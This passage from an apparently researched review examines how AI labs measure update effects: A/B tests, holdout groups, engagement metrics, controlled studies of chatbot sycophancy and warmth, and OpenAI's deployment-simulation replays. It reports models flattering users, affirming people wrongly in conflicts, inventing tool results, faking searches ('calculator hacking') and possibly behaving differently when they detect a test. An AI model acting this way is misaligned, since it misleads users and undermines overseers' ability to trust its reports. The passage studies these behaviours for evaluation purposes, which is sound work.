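The effects of a test can also outlast it. One Bing bug gave people such a bad experience that their behavior had not fully recovered three months later. If a company reuses the same groups for its next experiment, the old effect can distort the new result, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend reassigning users each time. If a chatbot has memory, memories saved under the new version may also carry over when a user returns to the old one.

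### Reactions that depend on other people

An A/B test normally assumes that a user's reaction doesn't depend on which version other people get. A public release breaks this assumption because people read the announcement and, as with HH, can compare their chats with other people's.

A lab could capture some of this by assigning whole countries or workplaces to a version, but it would then have far fewer independent units to compare. A test on 20 million people in 20 countries would, for many purposes, have a sample size closer to 20.

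Even assigning users individually can fail to keep the groups separate. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a study that people with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. If a test assigns accounts or devices, the same person can end up in both groups, which makes the measured difference smaller than the real one.

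### Measuring effects over months

Google faced a similar problem with ads on its search pages. Showing more ads might bring in more money at first, but people might gradually learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains that running an A/B test for longer was not enough, because the immediate effect of the ads kept shifting with the seasons and with other changes to Google's systems. Even small shifts could hide the slow change in users.

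The researchers ran the test for months and then showed both groups the same ads. Any difference that remained had to come from what people had learned during the test.

This gave an answer only after the test ended. To follow the change as it happened, Google added another group that got the new version for just one day. It picked this group afresh each day from users who normally had the old version. On any given day, the one-day group and the long-term group saw the same ads and differed only in their past experience.

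The results showed that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years and reported that this was good for both users and the business, although a short test might have favored more ads.

A chatbot lab could use the same design to compare people who have had an agreeable model for three months with people trying it for the first time. If the experienced group brought it more personal decisions or sought fewer second opinions, that would suggest they had learned to depend on it. The lab would have to turn off memory for both groups, or it couldn't tell whether the users had changed or the chatbot knew them better. Also, people who get a different personality for a single day will probably notice, whereas few people notice an extra ad.

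Labs make many small changes, so they also need to know what the changes do together. *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* describes how platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day but keep a "holdout group" of users who receive none of the changes. Comparing this group with everyone else shows the combined effect over a longer period. Each of OpenAI's five updates to GPT-4o might have made the model only slightly more agreeable, too little for that update's A/B test to detect, but a holdout group could have revealed the combined increase.

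Holdout groups, which keep the old model, only work if they stay comparable to the users who get the new one. If unhappy users leave one group faster than the other, the people who remain are no longer a random sample. The lab also has to pay to keep the old model running, and it can't in good conscience withhold every update. If it discovers that the old model responds badly to suicidal users, it has to fix the model for the holdout group too, and the comparison no longer includes the effect of that fix.

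When a lab can't wait months, it can try to predict the later result from an early measurement, called a surrogate outcome. Google used its long studies to build a model that predicted users' long-term reactions from the quality of the ads. The model worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ads system, but reactions to changes in the look of the page were much harder to predict. A study usually took about three months, so Google had few examples to build the model from.

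A surrogate correctly predicts an update's effect on a later outcome only if the update affects that outcome entirely through the surrogate, and if the surrogate and the outcome are related in the same way as in the older data. An update that makes the model more flattering could violate both assumptions.

Suppose a lab knows from past data that 70% of users who return every week say six months later that the chatbot has helped them reach a goal, compared with 40% of other users. Half of all users return every week, so 55% of all users say they were helped. An update raises the share who return every week to 54%, and the lab uses the old rates to predict that 56.2% of all users will say they were helped. But the update brings people back by flattering them, and only 66% of weekly users now say the chatbot helped them. The true result is 0.54 × 66% + 0.46 × 40% ≈ 54%, which is lower than before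 the update even though more people return.

### Is daily return a good goal?

Kohavi and colleagues describe a Bing experiment in which a bug gave some people very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the ads looked more relevant next to the poor results. If Bing had used these two metrics to choose a version, it would have chosen the one with worse search results.

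To find a better measure, they split the monthly number of queries into parts:

queries = users × visits per user × queries per visit.

Total queries depend on the number of users, how often each one visits, and how many queries they make per visit. An A/B test can't show whether a new version attracts more users, because the lab decides how many are in each group. More queries per visit may mean that people are struggling. "Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments: Five Puzzling Outcomes Explained", which covers experiments on the Bing search engine, therefore recommends aiming to increase visits per user, because satisfied people come back more often.

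OpenAI defends its interest in return visits with nearly the same argument. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says that it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about clicks or time spent, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. It also counts how many people come back each day, week or month, and treats their return as a sign of usefulness. OpenAI said in the post that it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term.

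The argument is stronger for a search engine than for a chatbot. Someone who gets bad search results will eventually try another search engine, but someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot that praises them may not realize the advice is bad, and may come back for the praise. A return visit can reflect usefulness or dependence, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between them. The period the lab chooses also matters. Many useful tools don't need daily use, so a daily target gives a lab more reason to encourage a habit than a monthly one does.

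In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to Quartz, OpenAI uses yellow, orange and red to show how urgently it needs to improve its products. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley wrote of intense competitive pressure and said the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. One goal in a linked memo was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had declared another Code Orange that spring to deal with sycophancy.

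The memo doesn't show that OpenAI planned to make ChatGPT more flattering, because daily users can also increase when new people sign up or the service becomes faster. A memo from Sam Altman that December was more specific about a method, calling for "better use of user signals", meaning feedback such as users' choices between two answers. Schechner and colleagues report that such signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic but had greatly increased daily use. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst side effects. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

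Some critics think it is dangerous to train chatbots to keep people coming back. Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this training carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Jim Steyer, who runs the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, compares the practice to social media companies' pursuit of engagement.

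Advertising has added to these worries. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says the company does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. A commentary published by Advisor Perspectives (2026) expresses doubt that OpenAI can keep the pledge on time spent. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026, writes in a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next that the company reportedly already optimizes for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. A company could do that without breaking a promise about time spent, since a person who visits briefly every day still counts as a daily user.

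Critics are right that a higher return rate isn't evidence of benefit, but they haven't shown how much of ChatGPT's growth came from dependence. A month-long study by OpenAI and MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, but this may be partly because people who are already struggling use ChatGPT more.

A lab can still measure return visits. Kohavi and colleagues recommend increasing revenue only if doing so doesn't reduce measures such as visits per user. A chatbot lab could likewise accept a higher return rate only if sycophancy and signs of dependence don't rise with it. OpenAI measured sycophancy in its A/B tests of GPT-5, so the sycophancy part of this rule is already practical.

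OpenAI's goals have since changed again. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, made "time-discounted revenue" its main metric in a December 2026 memo. This means expected future revenue, with later income counting for less. According to *OpenAI筹备IPO* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the memo, Brockman told employees to focus directly on revenue instead of proxies such as weekly users, although OpenAI still plans to increase its 1.2 billion weekly users.

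In principle, counting future revenue gives OpenAI a reason to avoid updates that please people now but drive them away later. Kohavi and colleagues recommend a similar measure, the total value of a customer over time. But Brockman also wrote that most projects should aim for results over shorter periods, such as six months. Harm that takes longer to drive users away could easily go unnoticed, and if harmed users keep paying, the harm may never show up in revenue.

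## How do sycophancy and warmth affect people in controlled studies?

Controlled studies can measure whether a chatbot makes people surer of a wrong opinion or less willing to apologize to a friend. An A/B test can show that people return to the chatbot more often, but it can't show these effects. In a controlled study, researchers recruit people, randomly assign them to different versions of a chatbot, give them a task to do with it, and question them afterwards. Researchers can also test personalities that no lab would want to release.

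Controlled studies can measure people's approval of a chatbot separately from its benefit to them. Approval covers ratings, trust and the wish to use the chatbot again, while benefit covers gains such as accurate beliefs, better work or better relationships.

### Extra flattery did not raise ratings

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four personas from GPT-5.4-mini by changing only its system prompt. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence, while staying respectful. The "soft-sycophantic" persona was told to look for reasons why the user might be right and to disagree only gently. The "hard-sycophantic" persona was told to agree even at the expense of accuracy. The fourth, a baseline, got no persona instructions.

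All four versions scored 53–54% on a general knowledge test, so the prompts had not changed the model's general knowledge. The researchers then asked questions that invite common misconceptions and repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The final answer was right 81.9% of the time with the objective persona, 59.6% with the baseline, 44.7% with the soft persona and 8.7% with the hard one.

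Next, 200 people each talked with one persona about three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective persona scored 0.78 points below the baseline for respect, 0.64 below for satisfaction and 0.52 below for trust. It also scored well below both sycophantic personas for respect and satisfaction.

Neither sycophantic persona did significantly better or worse than the baseline, though estimated satisfaction was slightly lower for both. The baseline was already very agreeable. It matched the user's stated opinion in 72–80% of cases on tests where a neutral model would do so half the time.

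A lab would therefore have had little reason to expect better ratings from making this model more flattering, and should have expected worse ratings from making it much more candid. User ratings also would not have revealed the flattering model's loss of accuracy. Between the baseline and the hard persona, accuracy under pressure fell by 51 points, but ratings hardly changed.

The study could have missed a small gain. With about 50 people per persona, its margins of error imply that it could reliably detect only differences in respect ratings of about 0.35 points or more. Average satisfaction with the baseline was already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. An A/B test with hundreds of thousands of users can detect much smaller differences, so these results don't contradict HH's success in OpenAI's tests.

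Naveed and Fain also tested whether candor improved people's work. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbors. They got feedback from their assigned persona at least twice and then revised their drafts. People with the objective persona added about 15 words, compared with 7 for the soft persona. An AI grader that did not know which persona each person had used found no significant difference in final quality. The margins of error rule out differences from the baseline much larger than 0.2 points on a scale of 0 to 5. The emails may have been too easy for better feedback to matter.

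The researchers measured accuracy on test questions and approval in policy discussions, so no participant compared a correct answer with a false one. The study therefore doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The prompts also changed both tone and agreement, so people may have disliked the objective persona's manner more than its opinions.

Tests of other models make that explanation plausible. *FIGS* (2026) reports that an instruction to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight models. But it also made seven of them fail more often to validate users when validation was due, and about half of the new failures were severe. In a smaller test of four assistants, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased such failures in two. A lab that corrects sycophancy with one blunt instruction may therefore lose some approval because the model has become cold.

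### Advice about personal conflicts

Undeserved agreement can do more damage when the conversation is about someone who isn't there to give their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

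The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

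| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" (7-point scale) | Change in willingness to repair (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone also varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures compare people who got affirmation with people who got criticism. Participants with an imagined conflict also wrote a message to the other person. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of messages after criticism and 50% after affirmation.

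In the live chat, people nevertheless rated the affirming chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. A lab that looked only at those ratings would have chosen the version that made people less willing to reconcile.

However, the experiment compared two extremes. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the live chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", with no neutral version. The difference of 1.04 points could mean that affirmation made people surer of themselves, that condemnation made them less sure, or both. The researchers explain that a neutral version is hard to design because people often took neutral replies as approval.

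It is also unclear whether affirmation harmed the people in the live chat. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. Fault was clearer in the imagined conflicts, but those participants had no real relationship at stake.

The effect on willingness to repair was two to three times as large for imagined conflicts as for real ones. A lab that relied on tests with written scenarios might therefore predict the direction of the effect correctly but overestimate its size.

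A later, longer project by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included five experiments with 3,075 people, one of them over three weeks. Its neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and two of the experiments added a chatbot that challenged the user. The sycophantic chatbot provided emotional support immediately, but over time people found dealing with other humans more effortful and less satisfying. The neutral comparison makes this stronger evidence that affirmation itself is harmful, beyond any effect of criticism.

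### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their position on a topic such as gun control and how certain they were of it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to chatbots.

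Conversations with sycophantic chatbots left people with more extreme and more certain views, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic ones. Rathje and colleagues attribute the change in attitudes mainly to one-sided facts, but PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people's enjoyment came from validation. If so, a lab might be able to keep some of the validation while presenting the facts more evenly.

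Naveed and Fain found differences in the same direction as Rathje and colleagues, though their study of 200 people can't establish them firmly. Opinions moved further from neutral in 26–28% of discussions with the baseline and sycophantic personas, compared with 19% for the objective one. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective persona and 4% with the baseline. Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas, but that figure counts changes in any direction, including toward neutral. The two studies also used different topics, and a four-day workweek is probably less tied to people's identity than gun control.

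A chatbot can make people overconfident without praising them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. If a chatbot offers only examples that fit a person's guess, the person seems to gain evidence but can't learn from those examples that the guess is wrong. People who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average, an effect indistinguishable from that of a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. A lab that compares a new model only with its current one could miss this problem, because both may have it.

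### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested models, not people. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with known answers about medicine, trivia, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

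Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 6.8 points on plain questions and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion and stated a false belief, such as feeling down about everything and thinking the Earth is flat.

Most of the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a lab that ran only those tests could have concluded that the training had changed only their style.

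Extra training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. This suggests that warmth caused the warm models' higher error rates, but the control isn't perfect, because a concise style might itself improve accuracy.

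In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison by also training models on replies with their original tone. They used a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One Llama model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 74% to 65% whether the replies were warm or unchanged. A DeepSeek model lost 27 points in mathematics with the unchanged replies and 23 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the decline came from a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

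Training the models on 4,803 examples that better matched the tests eliminated most of the accuracy loss. The Llama model kept its truthfulness score after warm training and lost only one point in mathematics. Models can therefore be made warmer without losing much accuracy, at least on some tasks.

Both papers could be right about the models they studied. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, with 7–8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the earlier study, the smallest model was the only one that clearly lost general knowledge. The cold-style control worked on much larger models, but neither study included a large model trained on replies with an unchanged tone, which would be the most direct test.

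Sycophancy was harder to remove than factual errors. After Shi and colleagues trained the Llama model to use a suitable tone for each subject, it avoided sycophancy in only 9.6% of test cases, up from 3.7%.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a link between warmth and sycophancy by a different method. They added a "steering vector" to a model's internal activity as it wrote:

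h′ = h + λv,

where h is the model's usual activity at one layer, v is a direction associated with seeking a relationship, and λ sets the strength. A positive λ made the model more personal and emotional, and a negative one made it more formal. As λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5, the sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. Most other test scores stayed within 2–5% of normal for values between −1 and 1. Warmth may thus affect a model's willingness to disagree more than its knowledge.

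Warmth had little effect on people's judgment when the advice stayed the same. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined conflicts, people received the same verdict in either a close friend's tone or a machine-like one. The tone made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A lab that makes a model warmer should therefore check whether the model's advice has also changed, especially for users who are upset and mistaken.

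### What changes over a month

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. Kirk and colleagues also ran a month-long trial, in which 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday. Each person's chatbot had one of five values of λ, from −1 to 1, and each person talked about either personal matters or politics. Some of the chatbots could remember earlier conversations.

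In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only about 4 points. Ratings of the warmer versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session, while those of the colder versions had risen by 0.19. The gap in session t was therefore roughly

11 − 0.36(t − 1).

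A two-week test with ten weekday sessions would have shown an average advantage of about 9.4 points, more than double the advantage at the end of the month. People never found the warmer versions significantly more helpful.

People liked moderately relationship-seeking models best, at a λ of around 0.5, and liked the strongest version less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. If users like one increase in warmth, a lab can't assume they will also like the next.

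Some signs of attachment grew even as the appeal faded. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. These ratings averaged 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster. People who used these versions also became more interested in future AI companionship. But at the end of the month, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the colder versions. The margins of error rule out a benefit to emotional health larger than about 0.05 standard deviations, which is very small.

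Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of "dependency formation", because their sadness at parting rose while their liking fell. They estimate that relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case for every 23 people, compared with relationship-avoiding ones. "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, which does not show that anyone used the chatbot compulsively. The classification relies on one question about sadness, and sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

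The month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT studied the chatbot's manner less directly. The researchers randomly assigned 981 participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

Only comparisons between the assigned conditions support causal claims. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People using the voice versions at first seemed less lonely and dependent than those using text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

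In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less social with other people. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use it. The finding that voice's advantage shrank with heavier use has the same weakness, since the researchers randomly assigned the voice but not the amount of use.

In both trials, a month of personal conversations did not make people feel better. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who talked about personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who talked about politics. Differences in design may explain why the trials' results on dependence seem to conflict. Personal conversations increased reliance in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but the comparison was with political debates, not open-ended chats. The measure of reliance also included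 acting on the chatbot's advice, which people can do because they find it useful, without becoming emotionally dependent.

### Why preferences look strong in some studies and weak in others

Expressing each difference as a share of its rating scale allows a rough comparison:

| Study | Versions compared | Measure | Advantage of the more agreeable or warmer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naveed and Fain | Baseline and objective | Satisfaction | 16% |
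| Naveed and Fain | Hard-sycophantic and baseline | Satisfaction | −3% (not significant) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming and condemning, live chat | Answer quality | 8% |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding, first session | Engagingness | 11% |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding, twentieth session | Engagingness | 4% |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding, whole month | Helpfulness | 0% |

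The measured effects of sycophancy and warmth depend heavily on what the researchers asked and when, and also on which two versions they compared. Surprisingly, a chatbot lost less approval by condemning people's behavior than by disagreeing about plastic bans. Perhaps people who describe a conflict and ask for a judgment are more prepared for criticism.

The preference can look weaker still in the data that labs use for training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In data from Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site later renamed LM Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of cases and the less agreeable one in 20%. The two answers were equally agreeable in the other 52%. In Community Alignment, another of the collections, raters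 from five countries chose the more and less agreeable answers almost equally often.

When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena visitors favored the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, but Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. This difference doesn't show up in the averages. Chatbot Arena visitors write their own messages and choose the answers they like, while paid raters may judge more impartially, partly because of their instructions. If so, a lab that relies on paid raters could underestimate how much its users will like undeserved agreement.

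### How well do paid participants predict real users?

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing weeks, and 91% of those who began the conversations reached the final session. Payment keeps people in a study who would otherwise have left, which makes the comparison between versions fairer but means the trial can't be used to predict how many users will leave. In ordinary use, people who tire of a warm chatbot can stop using it, and people who grow attached can talk to it for hours. Participants in the trial couldn't choose how much to use the chatbot in this way, so the results may overstate the effect on people who would have lost interest and understate it for those most at risk.

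Small samples also contain very few people in crisis. At the rate OpenAI estimated for its weekly users, one or two of Kirk and colleagues' 2,028 participants would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. Ethics rules limit these studies further. Cheng and colleagues, for example, chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. Their experiments show that flattery can affect ordinary people, but not how often it contributes to a breakdown.

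Participants also usually talk to a chatbot that has no memory of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. This supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that memory makes sycophancy worse. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory had almost no effect on how much people liked the chatbot, so the added sycophancy might not show up in ratings. A study without memory could therefore underestimate how sycophantic the same model will be with someone who uses it regularly.

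The direction of an effect probably carries over to real users more reliably than its size. Several studies using different models and tasks found that people rate a chatbot lower when it disagrees with them. The size of the effect varied with the topic, the length of the study and the alternative participants were offered, conditions that will differ for a lab's users.

A lab could remove one source of error by comparing its current model with its actual candidate instead of using invented personas. None of these studies did that, so the differences they tested are much larger than most updates would make. Smaller differences take more people to detect. A lab would need roughly 600 people per version to detect a difference of 0.1 points in respect, instead of Naveed and Fain's 0.35, but that is still far fewer than in a typical A/B test.

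## Can a lab simulate a release before it happens?

A lab can learn a good deal about a candidate model without recruiting anyone. It can have the candidate answer messages from stored conversations with earlier models. It can also have another language model play the user in entire new conversations. Neither test exposes users to a bad update, so a lab can try many more versions this way than in A/B tests.

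### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls its replay method "deployment simulation". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick recent user messages at random, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
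4. Have automated graders count the known kinds, and treat each rate as a forecast for the release.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates.

For the woman who asked whether to remove her sister from the wedding guest list, a replay keeps her question and everything before it, but replaces the old model's answer with one from the candidate model.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases of reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content and made-up tool results. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and left out Enterprise accounts, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files.

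Replays are also harder for a model to detect as tests, which matters because a model that detects a test may behave differently. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to pick out tests, flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost 100% of conventional tests.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

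OpenAI compared the replays with Challenging Prompts, a set of tests it already used for launch decisions, built from real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. For misbehaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

Those percentages come from 13 cases pooled over three releases, of which the replays got 12 right and Challenging Prompts got 7. In three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts got wrong, neither the old nor the new model had given any bad answers about extremism, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replays were right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The 13 cases also cover only large changes, and a lab can't know beforehand which rates will change that much. Over all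 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the replays were right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

The replays also forecast the rates, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is 15 or about 7. A lab can also forecast without a simulation by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but were no better overall. They beat it in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and in 3 of the 9 where rates changed less.

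The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

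The replays correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But their forecast was 21 times too low for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search.

Calculator hacking was also the method's only success at finding a new behavior. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, before OpenAI was looking for it. Williams and colleagues later replayed that release and found that their automated audit would have caught it. This is a single case of a fairly common behavior, so it doesn't show how often the audit would catch others.

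OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that it committed to them in advance, but the ones in the table come from a setup that the researchers improved after the launch and before they looked at the results. The forecasts OpenAI filed before the launch showed no statistically reliable advantage over either Challenging Prompts or the assumption of no change.

### Where the errors came from

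A replay can go wrong because the test setup differs from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / actual = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / actual).

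The first ratio differs from 1 only if the conversations have changed, and the second only if the setup is unrealistic. The two errors can partly cancel, for example if old conversations make a forecast too low and the setup makes it too high.

With a perfectly realistic setup, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the setup must have made the calculator-hacking error at least eight times larger. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the way ChatGPT does, and they have since fixed it.

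Tools are harder to reproduce, because web pages and files change and a test shouldn't let an unreleased model alter real ones. For coding work, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools. When that model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool results, a judge model could no longer distinguish real transcripts from simulated ones.

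### Testing the model or testing the app

An unrealistic setup can distort tests of sycophancy too. Outside researchers mostly test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send messages directly to a model. But most people use an app, where the company may add a system prompt, memory, safety filters and routing between models.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same accounts of personal conflicts to four chatbots through both routes and collected 57,000 responses. They measured whether a chatbot validated the writer, softened its criticism, accepted the writer's framing, or told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault. Averaged over the four measures, the rates were:

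| Chatbot | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

A tester who used only the API would have underestimated the sycophancy of three of these products. DeepSeek differed most on the last measure, absolving both sides in 82.3% of conflicts through the API and 43.0% in the app. Klem and Peters could not determine which features of the apps caused the differences. Some of what they counted as sycophancy, such as validating a writer's feelings, can also be ordinary kindness.

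*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that testing through the API instead of the app can distort a comparison between an old model and its replacement. A simulated user brought delusions, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience to GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 20-exchange conversations. In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much as it did in the app and GPT-5 showed slightly less, so an API test would have exaggerated the improvement.

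The study included only 14 conversations per model and route, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Kirgis and colleagues also found that behavior through the same API endpoint reversed between tests two months apart, so an outside test can go out of date without any announcement.

A lab can avoid most of these problems because it controls the whole product, but it has to test the candidate model with the system prompt, memory and routing that users will get. Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm leave out Claude's system prompt, so their results don't predict what people will see in the app.

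### Replays without private data

People outside a lab can't see its users' conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with its newer models.

The forecasts were less accurate but still useful. Williams and colleagues report that the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In about 64% of cases, the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

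Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain some of the loss in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Errors were far larger for misbehavior involving tools and long tasks, which people rarely gave to chatbots in 2023. Short conversations are also unlikely to reveal sycophancy that appears only after a user argues back, or dependence that builds over weeks.

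Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four labs and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented conversations, and the two methods ranked those models in almost the same order. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. They could check the rates against real use only for their own company's products.

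### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, the user's words all come from the old conversation, and the replay ends after the candidate model writes one reply. The lab doesn't learn whether the user would have thanked the model, argued with it or closed the app. A replay forecasts how the model will behave, but it can't show how users will react or whether they will be better off.

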